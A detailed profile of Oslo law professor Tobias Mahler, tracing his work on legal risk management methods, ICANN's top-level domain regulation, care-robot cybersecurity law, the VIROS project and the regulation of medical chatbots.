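# Tobias Mahler: an Oslo law professor's path from legal risk management to AI regulation

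## Education, university posts and teaching in Oslo

Tobias Mahler is a professor of law at the University of Oslo who works on contracts, legal risk, internet governance and the regulation of robots and artificial intelligence. By 2024, he was also deputy director of the Norwegian Research Center for Computers and Law (NRCCL), the law faculty's center for law and information technology, according to the author biography *Tobias Mahler* on a blog about AI law. In his early research, Mahler asked whether lawyers could write better contracts by using the methods engineers and security specialists use to find and reduce dangers. When he began working on the European Union's main AI law, which is built around the idea of risk, he had already spent years studying what "risk" means in the disciplines that use it as a technical term.

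The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, and it entered into force in August 2024. It bans some uses of AI, applies its main safety and documentation requirements to systems it classes as "high-risk", and has separate rules for general-purpose models.

In *Contractual Risk Management in an ICT Context*, Mahler and Bing start from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) definition of risk, which combines the probability of an unwanted event with its consequences. Article 3(2) of the AI Act defines risk in nearly the same way, as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity. Both components matter. A one-in-ten chance of losing 100,000 kroner and a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing ten million both multiply to 10,000 kroner, but a small firm might survive the smaller loss and not the larger.

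Risk management is the organized work of finding risks and dealing with them. The University of Oslo's *Legal risk management*, a web page on Mahler's doctoral project, illustrates it with a bridge. An engineer notices that an earthquake could bring the bridge down, estimates how likely that is and how bad it would be, and decides whether the risk is acceptable. If it is not, the engineer compares the effect and cost of possible countermeasures. The risk that remains after the chosen measures are taken is called the residual risk.

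Legislative proportionality, an idea from constitutional law, concerns the burden that a law puts on those who must obey it, whereas risk concerns the harm that people may suffer. A proportionate law imposes no heavier burden than its aim requires, and the EU treaties bind the Union's legislators to this principle. If a yearly inspection is enough to keep elevators safe, a law that requires a monthly one is disproportionate.

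### The center for computers and law

Professors Knut S. Selmer and Jon Bing started research on computers and law at Oslo in 1970. The work got its own section in the Department of Private Law in 1971 and the name NRCCL in 1981 (Schartum, 2008, *Norwegian Research Center for Computers and Law*). The center still belongs to that department, so a scholar there who writes about EU safety regulation formally has private law specialists as colleagues.

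Schartum, who chaired the center at the time, thought the old division between private and public law suited computing poorly. Security standards for information technology can be a private-law matter, but they become a public-law matter when a government makes them part of its regulatory strategy. Researchers studying automated business transactions can also learn from work on automated decisions in public administration. On this view, it is quite ordinary for someone to start with contracts and move to regulation.

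In 2008 the center's fields were communications law and internet governance, media law and intellectual property, data protection and information security, electronic government, and electronic commerce, including its contracts. Some of this work was close to what people now discuss as AI. Bing published an article on "computer-friendly" legislation in 1977, while the center was studying the Norwegian housing benefit system. Schartum's 1993 doctoral thesis was based on a legal examination of the program code in the systems the Norwegian government used to automate its decisions. In the 1970s the center also took an active part in the work of two expert committees that did the preparatory work for Norway's first act on personal data files, passed in 1978.

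In 2008, the NRCCL and its sister unit for electronic government together had around thirty researchers and a library of some 10,000 volumes. In 2024, the University of Oslo's *Projects* listed two current projects, one on power and human dignity in digital working life and one on vulnerability in the "robot society" (VIROS). Mahler has worked on VIROS. The University of Oxford's *Lee Bygrave* lists Professor Lee A. Bygrave as the head of VIROS, and Internet Policy Review's *Lee Andrew Bygrave* lists him as director of the NRCCL.

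### Degrees and posts

The earliest items on Mahler's University of Oslo staff page date from 2004 and cover both risk analysis and the regulation of technology. One is a talk on using CORAS, a method for analyzing security risks in computer systems, for legal questions. Another is a paper with Thomas Olsen on how data protection law affects reputation systems, the online tools strangers use to rate one another.

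Mahler did his doctoral work within ENFORCE, a project funded by the Research Council of Norway that ran from January 2005 to October 2009. The NRCCL shared the project with an information science department at the University of Bergen and the computing division of SINTEF, a Norwegian research institute, so Mahler was a lawyer working among computer scientists.

The opening slide of *A Case Study on Legal Risk Management in ICT Outsourcing* (Mahler, 2007), a talk for a conference in Turku, Finland, lists him as "Tobias Mahler, LL.M." and gives his affiliation as the NRCCL. An LL.M. is a Master of Laws, usually a postgraduate degree that lawyers take after their initial legal training. The slide doesn't name the university or the subject of the degree.

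Mahler was scheduled to give his trial lecture on the afternoon of 31 August 2010 and defend his doctoral thesis the next morning, according to the University of Oslo's course timetable *LL.M. in ICT Law* (2010). The thesis, *Legal Risk Management*, develops and tests parts of a method that lawyers can use to look for potential problems in advance, especially in contracts. The law faculty published it the same year.

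The trial lecture was "The Lawyer in 2020". Its title recalls the British author Richard Susskind, who predicted in *The Future of Law* (1998) that lawyers would spend less time solving problems and more time managing risks in advance. Mahler and Bing open their article with that prediction. In 2009 Mahler had reviewed Susskind's later book *The End of Lawyers?* for the Norwegian journal *Lov & Data*, under a headline about whether lawyers were on their way to the Neandertal.

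The sources give fewer dates after 2010. The blog biography, apparently written in 2024, calls Mahler a professor but does not say when he was appointed, and it mentions no earlier associate professorship. It lists undated stays as a guest researcher at Stanford Law School and at the Max Planck Institute for foreign and international criminal law in Freiburg, Germany, and a research leave in 2024 at a law and society center of NOVA Law School in Lisbon.

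Filling the gaps from publication databases risks confusing Mahler with an antenna engineer of the same name. The entry *Tobias Mahler* on csauthors.net, a database of computer science authors, counts at least 18 papers between 2005 and 2023 but includes work by both. It lists a 2018 paper on designing antennas for wireless channels and a 2021 article on the cybersecurity of care robots.

### Teaching

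The center's main programme for students from abroad is a master's in information and communication technology law. In the autumn of 2010, its students took one course on intellectual property and another on electronic communications law and internet governance. Bing, Bygrave and others lectured, and that term's timetable lists Mahler only as a doctoral candidate.

The content has changed a good deal since then. The University of Oslo's *Programme structure* describes a degree of 90 credits, taken over three semesters in 15 months. Students begin in the autumn with internet governance. In the spring they take Cybersecurity Regulation and Robot Regulation, a compulsory subject that was not on the timetable in 2010. They write a thesis in the third semester. The recommended electives include data law, programming for lawyers, and a course on legal technology and AI.

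According to the University of Oslo, Robot Regulation covers autonomous vehicles, autonomous weapons, human-robot interaction and cyborgs. Students learn how the law handles the safety of these machines, who is liable when they cause damage, and what privacy and security rules apply. The course also covers AI more generally, including discrimination, transparency, police use and copyright. Groups of students choose their own topic with the teacher's agreement and practice presenting legal research with sound and images.

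The University of Oslo's elective on AI, *JUS5671*, covers how technology affects the work of lawyers. It has 22 hours of classes and at most 40 places. Students of the ICT law programme get priority, and other law students may apply once they have passed the first three years of their degree. Everyone must complete a programming or design exercise. A term paper of 2,000 to 3,000 words per student counts for two thirds of the grade, and the presentation of a draft counts for the rest.

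It is unclear how much of this teaching Mahler does. He researches robots, and the staff page lists a 2019 talk by him titled "Introduction to Robot law". But the course descriptions list no teachers and the programme description lists no head, so calling him the leader of the courses or the programme would be a guess.

Mahler's biography lists him as a co-founder of the Legal Innovation Lab Oslo (LILO), which the law faculty and its Centre for Experiential Legal Learning set up in spring 2021. According to the University of Oslo's announcement, the lab guides students who want to build legal technology, such as an app that gives the public cheaper legal help, and does not expect them to know how to program.

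The University of Oslo lists Mahler as main supervisor of Stuart Weinstein's doctoral thesis on AI tools and legal risk, two subjects that Mahler has also worked on. Weinstein argues that predictions of robot lawyers soon replacing human ones are exaggerated. He thinks organizations that want help with legal risk should reconsider expert systems, the rule-based programs of the 1980s, because they can show how they reach an answer.

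### Advice to public bodies

Mahler advised the European Commission as it prepared the Digital Services Act, the EU's 2022 law on online platforms, and he helps write technical standards for AI. He has also spoken to less specialized audiences. For 2023, his staff page lists a talk on AI and the Norwegian customs service and a podcast episode on whether ChatGPT would lead to robot lawyers.

Mahler's best-documented public service is from the same year, when the Research Council of Norway (Forskningsrådet) appointed him to an advisory group on AI research (Råd, 2023, *Frukostseminar om KI-satsinga med den rådgivande ekspertgruppa til Forskningsrådet*). The group had thirteen members and was led by Tanja Storsul. In September 2023 the Norwegian government launched a research initiative on AI and digital technology, worth at least one billion kroner from 2024 to 2028, and the council had to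 turn it into a programme. The council also held open meetings with 200 participants and received more than 110 written submissions.

At a public meeting that November, Storsul said the council was already spending about 700 million kroner a year on AI, and that the new billion would raise this to about 900 million a year. The increase was too small to transform Norwegian research by itself, and the group mainly hoped the money would set a direction for other funders.

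The group delivered its first memo, Forskningsrådet's *1. notat fra rådgivende ekspertgruppe for KI-satsingen*, on 15 November 2023. The group considered "digital technologies" too wide a field, so it narrowed the assignment to AI and whatever relates to it or makes it possible. The memo covers the government's three tracks: the consequences of AI for society, AI as a research field in itself, and the use of AI for innovation.

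The memo covers legal questions mostly under the heading of trust, where the group asked for research on privacy and surveillance, free expression, decision systems that rely on AI, and the regulation of technology. The group called much current AI immature and opaque. It wanted systems that were more accurate, easier to explain and more energy-efficient, and it asked researchers to measure how uncertain a model's results are before anyone bases a decision on them. A specialist in risk would surely agree with that last request, but the memo carries all thirteen members' names and does not attribute any passage to a particular member.

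A second memo, *Overordnede tiltak* ("Overall measures"), due on 20 December, was to propose how the initiative could meet the expectations in the first memo. The staff page lists it among Mahler's publications, with thirteen authors.

Forskningsrådet's *Skal opprette forskningssentre for kunstig intelligens* (2024) announced on 8 February that the council's board had decided to spend most of the billion on four to six AI research centers. Each would run for five years and work across disciplines and sectors, and together they could cost up to 850 million kroner. Forskningsrådet later funded the Norwegian Centre for Trustworthy AI as one of these centers, and the University of Oslo takes part in it. The center's researchers are to make AI systems more accurate, interpretable, inclusive and fair for use in policy, health and justice, which is close to what the thirteen had asked for in their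 first memo.

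## A risk method for lawyers, 2004 to 2015

In 2004 the Norwegian law firm Schjødt described its challenge as helping clients safeguard their opportunities and "calculating the risk". Mahler quoted this on an early slide of the 2007 talk in Turku and asked how lawyers should do that calculation. An engineer who has calculated the risk of a bridge collapse can name the method used, but lawyers usually can't. Mahler and Bing found that law firms advertising "legal risk management" used the phrase in its everyday sense, as a promise to keep clients out of expensive trouble, and rarely explained it by reference to a method.

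The method lawyers learn at university starts from a problem that already exists. They look for statutes and cases that bear on the facts, interpret them, resolve any conflicts between them and apply the result. But a lawyer drafting a contract has to deal with facts that don't exist yet. The usual aids are templates, checklists and old contracts. These save time, but Mahler and Bing thought risk analysis might help lawyers fit a contract to the deal and see which risks they had left out.

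A few Nordic scholars had already begun to connect risk management with legal work. Peter Wahlgren had compared risk analysts' tools, such as fault trees, with ordinary legal tasks and concluded that the tools could support many of those tasks. Petri Keskitalo had written about managing risk in individual contracts, and Jon Iversen about managing it across a company. Mahler and Bing thought the two levels could be combined, with a company deciding how much risk it will accept and its lawyers applying that limit to each contract. They kept the ISO vocabulary instead of translating it into legal terms, so that lawyers could work with the specialists who already used it.

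### Drawing risks with computer scientists

An early trial of the idea took place in TrustCoM, an EU-funded project on software for "virtual organisations", temporary alliances of companies that work together over a network. Its partners included BAE Systems, IBM, SAP and SINTEF. In *Report on Legal Issues*, which he edited for a team of lawyers, computer scientists and philosophers, Mahler (2005) admitted that the legal research had begun with abstract questions that weren't really tied to the rest of the project. The team solved this by working on the project's own business scenarios. Another project that included SINTEF, ENFORCE, supported Mahler's article with Bing.

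The team drew its risks in the graphical language of the CORAS method. On the CORAS website, the method's developers describe brainstorming sessions in which users, designers and managers, who each know a different part of a system, draw the risks as they talk. A diagram starts with a threat agent, often drawn as a stick figure, who sets off a series of events. These lead to an "unwanted incident", which reduces the value of something the client wants to protect.

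One scenario concerned a group of companies that hoped to fit an airline's planes with in-flight entertainment. The team took the viewpoint of the company that would integrate the aircraft's systems. In one diagram, a disloyal employee of a partner company passes confidential information to an outsider, and the information becomes public and loses its legal protection as a trade secret. In the reverse case, the integrator's own employee leaks the client's information, and the client sues for breach of a non-disclosure agreement.

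The team rated each risk by consequence and frequency, then looked for treatments for the major ones. Some treatments were purely contractual, such as a right to renegotiate if another company took over a partner. Others combined law and technology. For example, the contract could require a partner to delete data once it had finished an analysis.

A template from an earlier EU project, ALIVE, already contained many of the contractual measures in general form. The sessions mostly indicated how to adapt the template to this deal, and a lawyer still had to turn the drawings into contract language. A trial of this kind can't show whether an experienced lawyer with the same template would have done worse.

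### What makes a risk legal

Risk managers disagree about which risks count as legal risks. According to Lexgo's *What Does “Legal Risk” Mean?* (2015), some include breaches of anti-corruption law, such as bribery, because the company would break a law. Others treat them as a matter of behaviour and classify them under governance or operations. The classification can affect who has to deal with the problem. McCormick and Stears (2018), in the *Definition* chapter of *Legal and Conduct Risk in the Financial Markets*, connect the definition of legal risk with the allocation of responsibility, though they also discuss a school of thought that considers a definition unnecessary.

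In *Defining Legal Risk*, Mahler (2007) reviewed the definitions then in use, including those from enterprise and financial risk management, and found that they differed widely. He proposed a definition and classification that would hold in any context, based on norm theory, the part of legal theory that studies what legal rules consist of.

In its simplest form, a legal norm ties a condition to a consequence. For example, under the Norwegian data protection act of the time, the Data Inspectorate could impose a coercive fine on a company that committed certain offences. Mahler and Bing call such a fine a "normative event" because it results from applying a norm. By contrast, if a competitor obtains a company's business data and takes its customers, the loss results from how markets work.

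This gave them two senses of "legal risk": a narrow one, for risks that include a normative event, and a wide one, which may cover every risk related to legal norms. They defined legal risk management broadly enough to include other risks that lawyers can "treat" by legal means. The leak of business data therefore falls within the lawyer's job, because a confidentiality agreement can make it less likely.

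A breach of the law is not always an event in this sense. A company that processes personal data without meeting the statutory conditions acts unlawfully, but nothing has happened to it yet. The event occurs when another norm, such as the one on fines, takes effect. The disagreement about bribery then looks less deep, because one chain of events can contain both the bribe, which is behaviour, and the penalty, which is a normative event.

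### One clause through the whole method

The doctoral project based its steps on ISO 31000, the general international standard for risk management, and the University of Oslo describes the resulting methods as tentative. The case studies were meant to evaluate the methods and provide a basis for discussing whether legal risk management is useful at all. Mahler was similarly careful in the subtitle of the 2010 thesis, which refers to "elements of a method".

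The outsourcing case study, which Mahler presented in Turku, concerned a real dispute. The British energy supplier Powergen had outsourced customer services to Vertex, and the two ended up in court. The study covered services that made up 60 percent of the cost: back-office work and customer calls in India, and "Staywarm", a special account for elderly and vulnerable customers.

Mahler borrowed two techniques from preventive law, a movement that Louis M. Brown founded in the United States in the 1950s and modeled on preventive medicine. A "legal autopsy" is a search through a failed relationship for the first mistake. "Film rewinding" means going back to a point when someone could still have prevented the trouble.

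Looking back at the contract, Mahler found several weaknesses. The service level agreements, which set out how well Vertex had to perform, left out important aspects of Staywarm and provided no way to measure the work in India. Vertex could conceivably have met them while giving objectively poor service. Powergen also had to wait four years before it could leave the contract without a special reason. Mahler then returned to the situation in 2004 and asked whether the method would have helped Powergen avoid some of these problems.

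The clause on customer calls illustrates the steps. Mahler rated the risks only in words, so all the figures here are fictional, as is the wording of the clause. Suppose the draft says Vertex will answer calls "promptly".

The lawyer first sets the context by asking what Powergen wants from the deal and what it could lose. Powergen wants cheaper service but also wants to keep its customers, and these aims conflict. The lawyer also considers what Vertex wants and how far the parties trust each other. Another question is how well the law and the draft protect what Powergen values, and the word "promptly" protects very little of it.

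The next step is to identify what can happen and why. Vertex may answer slowly, and customers may leave. Powergen will then want to end the contract, but if it can't prove that the service was less than "prompt", it has to stay for four years. At this step, Mahler separates factual uncertainty, such as how fast Vertex will answer, from legal uncertainty, such as what a court will take "promptly" to mean.

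The third step is analysis, which Mahler called risk estimation. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance of poor service and, if that happens, a 60 percent chance that Powergen can't prove a breach. The chance of both is 0.5 × 0.6, or 30 percent. If that outcome would cost Powergen £5 million, the expected loss is £1.5 million. The lawyer also estimates the effect on the other party. Vertex might save on staff by answering slowly, so Powergen shouldn't expect Vertex to raise the problem.

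Evaluation means comparing the result with a limit the client has set. If Powergen accepts expected losses of up to £500,000 per risk, the expected loss here is three times the limit.

In the last step, treatment, the lawyer rewrites the clause so that Vertex must answer 80 percent of calls within 30 seconds and report the figures monthly, and Powergen can leave after three bad months. Vertex now has a reason to hire enough people, so the chance of poor service falls to 40 percent. The chance that Powergen can't prove poor service falls to 20 percent. The residual risk is 0.4 × 0.2 × £5 million, or £400,000, which is under the limit. If Vertex wants £300,000 extra for the stricter clause, Powergen should pay, because its expected loss has fallen by £1.1 million. Before negotiating, the lawyer checks that the new text is valid under the applicable law.

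Mahler adapted a scheme of quality requirements that software engineers use to address the risks that a new clause can create. A contract may be so hard to read that only lawyers understand it, or so long that no contractor reads it. It may also be unenforceable, or impossible to amend when circumstances change.

These are Mahler's actual ratings, from Powergen's point of view in 2004:

| Risk | Consequence | Likelihood | Treatment |
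|---|---|---|---|
| Poor service drives more customers away | High | Medium | Improve the exit terms and the service agreement for India |
| Powergen loses Staywarm debts | Medium | Medium | Clarify who is responsible for what |
| A lawsuit stops Powergen from ending the contract | Medium | Low | Accept the risk, or remove the right to seek interim court orders |
| A lawsuit causes extra cost and work | Low | Medium | Same as above |
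| Unauthorized data processing harms Powergen's reputation | Medium | Low | Monitor, document and notify |

Mahler also listed the unauthorized processing as an opportunity, since it might give Powergen grounds to end the contract.

The treatments fit the failures closely, but this is weaker evidence for the method than it looks, because Mahler already knew where the contract had failed when he rated its risks. The TrustCoM team looked ahead, but at a scenario in which no real company would gain or lose anything. A better test would apply the method to a live contract and compare the outcome with those of similar contracts drafted without it. Mahler was aware that a good result might have other explanations. On a slide headed "Chain of causality?", he listed the method beside factors such as experience, a good model contract and competent project management.

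### The trouble with probabilities

Mahler had rated the likelihood of the two lawsuit risks as low and medium, and Powergen and Vertex did end up in court. One outcome can't show whether those ratings were right. An engineer may have failure records for thousands of similar parts, but a lawyer often has only a single contract between two companies.

Mahler and Bing raised this objection themselves. They had no doubt that analysing the consequences of an event is useful. But lawyers find reasoning about probabilities unfamiliar (an old Latin saying is *judex non calculat*, the judge does not calculate), and Mahler and Bing left open how far it would help them.

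In the outsourcing study, Mahler broke the estimate into parts and kept it rough. The lawyer can use data or experience, such as a supplier's record, for the factual part, and applies the law to an imagined case for the legal part, which is close to what lawyers do anyway. The results are ratings of high, medium or low, which are enough to rank risks.

This answer is reasonable for deciding what to negotiate about first, but weaker when the client has to decide whether a risk is acceptable. In the fictional example, if the lawyer had put the chance of failing to prove a breach at 15 percent instead of 60, the expected loss would have been £375,000 and Powergen would have left the clause alone. Words such as "medium" make this problem harder to see, since two lawyers may mean quite different things by them.

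But even a rough ranking may be better than current practice. Mahler told the Canadian legal magazine Lexpert that lawyers often negotiate over terms that carry "no real risk", where the real issue is whether the language sounds nice or the contract is complete. In the same article, Matthew Whalley of the law firm Berwin Leighton Paisner said that lawyers struggle to put numbers on risk because they look for perfect ones. He suggested starting with how many of a company's contracts end in disputes and what those disputes have cost.

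More data may also help. In *Legal Analytics for Risk Management and Compliance*, Restrepo Amariles and Charlotin describe how companies can use machine learning on large collections of legal data to predict risks. This should work best for disputes that often recur in similar form, and much less well for those over a custom-made outsourcing deal.

### Drawing legal rules

CORAS had been designed for security, and the TrustCoM team soon found its limits. A diagram could show an employee passing on information, but not whether a contract prohibited it. *Specifying Legal Risk Scenarios Using the CORAS Threat Modelling Language* (Vraalsen, Lund, Mahler and colleagues, 2005) listed requirements based on such experiences and proposed additions to the language.

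The additions let a user mark who holds a right, what someone may, must or must not do, and which clause is the source of the rule. Deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, inspired the additions. One model contract prohibited members of a business network from using each other's confidential information unless an agreement allowed it. In the team's drawing of this clause, lines connect the member to the prohibited use and to the permitted exception, and both carry the clause number.

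The team drew another clause, on how to mark information as confidential, as a flowchart. A company can do this in writing or orally, but it must confirm an oral designation in writing within 14 days. The last step is to check whether the designation is valid. A manager can follow the flowchart without reading the clause. The team intended this because legal texts are difficult for people without legal training.

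Mahler kept working on this for about a decade. *Visualising Legal Risk* (2009) presented a way to model legal risks in pictures, and *Tool-supported Legal Risk Management* (2010) dealt with software support for the method. The University of Oslo also lists a 2012 talk, "A Graphical User Interface for Legal Texts?", and a 2014 chapter on visualising legal norms in a book honouring Bing.

In a 2011 slide presentation, SINTEF reported that system developers found CORAS too simplistic and its icons cumbersome, while risk analysts said they had been doing something similar for years with the drawing program Visio. Legal rules are also difficult to draw because a simplified picture may leave out a word that a later dispute depends on. The TrustCoM team couldn't yet say exactly what its symbol for ownership meant.

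### Compliance and security in one assessment

The European project RASEN extended the method from contracts to compliance, meaning whether an organization obeys the rules that apply to it. The University of Oslo describes the project's aim as a form of legal risk management that organizations can combine with security risk assessments. One case study dealt with eHealth applications for hospitals.

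Esayas, Mahler and Solhaug explained the reason for this in the journal *Lov & Data* in 2015. Organizations protect their computer systems out of self-interest, but also because laws on information security require it, so they often need to understand technical and legal risks together. Suppose an intruder could copy a hospital's patient records, and a better security system would cost €100,000. If it saves an expected €70,000 in repairs and €60,000 in fines, it is worth buying, but a security team and a legal department that each count only their own losses will both reject it. (These figures are fictional too.)

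Esayas and Mahler had found compliance risks hard to identify. One three-hour meeting had turned up only one. In response, they developed a five-step process in which users enter each legal requirement in a template, and software can then use the template's standard phrases to draw part of the risk diagram.

### Legal risk management today

In 2006 Mahler and Bing wrote that no generally accepted method for legal risk management existed. There is now an international guideline on managing legal risk, ISO 31022 (ISO, 2020). It covers roles, resources and awareness within an organization. One annex gives an example of a matrix for identifying legal risks, and another is a checklist of contract clauses, with a reminder that most of the issues are ultimately business ones. The software maker VisiRule used a table from the checklist annex to structure a questionnaire on contract risks, the kind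 of tool support Mahler wrote about in 2010.

Christophe Collard and Ivar Timmer, in the Oxford handbook chapter *Legal Risk Management*, attribute the field's growth to regulators increasingly requiring companies to manage risk systematically. They recommend a cycle of identifying, analysing, evaluating, treating and reviewing legal risks. The outsourcing study has nearly the same steps, but these come from general risk management, so the similarity is not evidence of Mahler's influence. Collard and Timmer also want all departments to share a language for risk, and lawyers to combine legal knowledge with business skills.

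The definition of legal risk is still disputed. Collard and Timmer try to balance causal definitions, based on where a risk comes from, with consequential ones, based on what it leads to. Whether bribery counts as a legal risk depends on which definition a company chooses. Mahler returned to the subject in 2022 with a talk on legal risk management and corruption risks.

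## From internet domain names to robots, 2011 to 2024

Mahler's *Legal Risk Assessment of Introducing a New Internet Top-Level Domain* (2011) is about applicants for new generic top-level domains (gTLDs), internet endings such as .com or .music that don't belong to a country. Unlike most companies, these applicants had to assess their legal risks. The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), the private body that coordinates domain names, was about to accept applications. Every applicant needed a contingency plan, which ICANN would score. Mahler explained that to get the highest score, applicants had to show that they had thoroughly identified the key risks, including legal ones, and how likely each was.

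A whole class of applications then failed, those from companies that planned to keep an ending to themselves. Heinz had applied for .ketchup, L'Oréal for .beauty and Amazon for .book. In *Assessing legal risks of closed generic top-level domains*, Mahler (2014) attributed the problem to ICANN's standard contract, which prohibits the operator of an ending from registering more than a few names there for itself. ICANN can grant an exemption if the operator keeps all the names for its own use, passes none to anyone else, and the public interest doesn't require the prohibition. Google wanted .blog for itself but also wanted its users to publish blogs there, which probably broke the second condition. The third condition was vague, so it was hard to say whether the public had an interest in keeping .author, which Amazon had applied for, open to independent writers.

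Companies had already applied when ICANN settled the question of exclusive use of generic words as domain endings. Its committee of government representatives advised that such use should serve a public interest goal, and in June 2013 ICANN put the applications for exclusive use on hold. Heinz withdrew, and Google and Amazon asked to open their endings to others.

Mahler asked readers to imagine being lawyers in 2010 for a drug company that wanted .pharma for its own use. They would follow much the same steps as in the outsourcing study. He listed three risks: ICANN could forbid the exclusive use, a competition authority or court could make the company admit its competitors, or ICANN could end the contract because of a breach. In each case the company would lose the whole project, so he rated all three consequences as severe. He rated their likelihoods as "very likely", "unlikely" and "rare",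 which made the risks critical, high and medium respectively. A company might decide that it must treat critical risks, should treat high ones and only has to monitor medium ones. The drug company could open .pharma to competitors, apply for a trademark instead or drop the project.

The case also changed Mahler's account of legal risk. In his work with Bing, the typical legal event was something like a fine. But nobody fined or sued Heinz, which apparently gave up because it had understood the rules. Mahler now defined legal risk more simply, as a risk whose source is a legal issue. Under this definition, the harmful event could be the client's own decision to withdraw.

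As a test of the method, this has the same weakness as the outsourcing study, because Mahler already knew what had happened when he chose "very likely". If he had chosen "possible", the risk would have been high instead of critical on the same matrix, and a bold company might have gone ahead. Mahler argued that a careful reader of ICANN's guidebook could have found the problem. He pointed it out in 2012, but admitted that he hadn't known about closed generic endings before the application deadline. The applicants may have seen the risk and gambled, but outsiders can't tell because ICANN did not publish that part of the applications.

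The assessment also covers only the applicant's possible losses. It includes competitors shut out of .pharma as a possible source of lawsuits, whereas the public debate was largely about the harm to those competitors and to consumers.

ICANN has since made this risk easier to see. Its *Closed Generics* (2024), a draft text for the next guidebook, warned that the board would not permit applications for closed generics until it had an approved way to judge whether they served the public interest. The next round drew more than 1,600 applications by its deadline in August 2026, according to CADE's *ICANN receives more than 1,600 applications in 2026 new gTLD round*. The evaluation fee is $227,000, but under ICANN's *New gTLD Program Applicant Guidebook*, applicants can get a refund if they withdraw because ICANN has materially changed the rules.

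### Governing by contract

ICANN can't pass laws, but it can set rules for companies all over the world because nobody can run a gTLD without a contract with ICANN. An operator that loses its contract loses the gTLD. Viellechner (2019), in *The transnational dimension of constitutional rights*, describes how such arrangements, mostly made by contract between private parties, fill gaps when states can't agree on international law or move too slowly.

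After the 2012 round began, governments asked ICANN for more safeguards, and ICANN added them to its standard agreements with the companies that run domain endings and those that sell names. In *Regulating Online Content through the Internet Architecture*, Bricteux notes that the safeguards require compliance with "all applicable laws" and include remedies such as suspending a domain name, and that ICANN adopted them without its usual consensus process. Bricteux feared that private companies would end up policing content without considering free expression.

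Mahler's book *Generic Top-Level Domains* (2019) examines ICANN as such a regulator, covering property rights, competition and consumer protection. Drawing on recent cases, he argues for more procedural fairness when ICANN introduces new domain endings. A company that loses before a public authority can usually go to court, but ICANN's applicants depend largely on review procedures that ICANN itself set up. He also wants ICANN's regulatory authority clarified, to keep it from overreaching. In 2018 he gave a talk called "ICANN Shall not Regulate", a phrase from ICANN's bylaws, which restrict its power over online services and their content.

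The University of Oslo lists the book among the results of SIGNAL, a research project whose publications are mostly about data protection and security. The list also includes two papers on care robots.

### A hacked care robot

The earlier paper, *Cloud services for robotic nurses?* (2018), which Mahler wrote with Eduard Fosch-Villaronga, Heike Felzmann and Maria Ramos-Montero, is about healthcare robots that rely on remote computers. Suppose a robot in a nursing home sends what it hears to another company's servers, which work out what a resident wants. This invented example illustrates problems the paper raises. It may be unclear which data protection duties apply. If the robot misunderstands and hurts someone, responsibility is spread across the manufacturer, the cloud company and the home. A resident with dementia may not understand where the recordings go, so their consent may not be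 meaningful. The cloud company may also want to use the recordings for another purpose later.

The four authors recommended that engineers, lawyers and others develop such robots together and assess the robots' effects during development. This approach resembles the TrustCoM sessions, except that the person most at risk is a patient who is not the lawyer's client.

Fosch-Villaronga and Mahler focused on one of these problems in *Cybersecurity, safety and robots* (2021). Safety usually means protection against accidents, and security means protection against attacks. EU law largely covered the two in separate sets of rules. The authors argued that this doesn't work for robots, because someone who breaks into a robot's software can make it move.

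For example, a manufacturer might leave a weak password on the remote maintenance account of a robot that helps an elderly woman out of her chair. An intruder could log in, look through the camera and raise the limit on how hard the arm may pull. The next morning, the robot could pull too hard, causing her to fall and break her hip.

In 2021, several laws applied to parts of this story. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) required whoever was responsible for the camera images to secure them, but it protects only personal data, and an intruder could change the arm without looking at any personal data. The Cybersecurity Act of 2019 created a framework for security certificates, but the manufacturer didn't have to get one. The Machinery Directive of 2006 covered dangerous movements but didn't expressly mention attacks.

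If the manufacturer sold the robot as a way to compensate for a disability, it was probably a medical device. The Medical Device Regulation deals with IT security mainly in an annex, and *Dissecting liabilities in adversarial surgical robot failures* (2020) criticizes the reliance on guidance that isn't legally binding. Fosch-Villaronga and Mahler concluded that legislators should treat cybersecurity as an inseparable part of safety.

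The EU has since closed part of this gap. Its new Machinery Regulation, which applies from January 2027, requires control systems to withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts that could create a hazard. That requirement fits the example of the intruder and the arm well. The Cyber Resilience Act, most of which applies from December 2027, requires basic security in connected products but excludes medical devices, so the woman's protection may still depend on what the manufacturer says the robot is for.

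New product liability rules should make it easier for her to get compensation if the manufacturer puts the robot on the market after 9 December 2026. According to *Regulatory and compliance*, an overview by the law firm Osborne Clarke, courts will presume that a proven defect caused any damage typical of it. Component suppliers can also share the liability, which partly answers the 2018 worry about divided responsibility.

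It remains unclear how likely such an attack is. The specialists in *Exploring care robots' cybersecurity threats from care robotics specialists' point of view* considered remote access, spying and eavesdropping the main threats. They also wanted more research on why anyone would attack a care robot, since the likelihood of an attack depends on the attacker's motive. Lawyers had the same trouble estimating the risks in a contract.

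### The VIROS project

Mahler could study these problems with roboticists in VIROS ("Vulnerability in the Robot Society"), a project that started in October 2019. The Research Council of Norway granted it 24 million kroner, according to LawTransform's *New project*. *Vulnerability in Robot Society (VIROS)*, an entry in Norway's research database Cristin, lists a total budget of 25.1 million kroner and an end date of December 2023, but Mahler still described the research as ongoing in 2024.

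Bygrave led the project with Mahler's assistance. The NRCCL worked with the robotics group at the university's Department of Informatics. Other participants included public bodies, consumer advocates, two Norwegian robotics companies and a Japanese one. According to *Robotics in Elderly Healthcare* (2023), a review of research projects, the plan was to test humanoid robots such as EVE, Lio and TIAGo with patients and nurses in hospitals and with elderly people at home.

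The University of Oslo sets out three hypotheses. The first is that designers and regulators must rethink how they handle security, privacy and safety as robots move out of factories and into places such as homes. The second is that "soft law", such as guidelines and standards, suits smart robots because the technology changes fast, though legislation may have to set some basic requirements. The third is that a careful choice of hardware and software can remove much of the danger. For example, a robot that navigates without a camera can't leak pictures of a bedroom.

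Early on, the researchers found that the Medical Device Regulation did not protect well enough against some risks from healthcare robots, particularly to mental health, and recommended that the EU revise it.

### When a chatbot is a medical device

The same regulation also matters for standalone software. In *Doctor Chatbot* (2023), Mathias Hauglid and Mahler examined when a medical chatbot counts as a medical device.

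Under the regulation, this depends on the manufacturer's intended purpose, as shown by the label, the instructions and the advertising. Diagnosing, monitoring and treating disease are medical purposes. A company that sells a chatbot for checking symptoms therefore has to meet the regulation's requirements, but one that offers the same language model as a general assistant usually doesn't, even if many people ask the assistant about chest pain.

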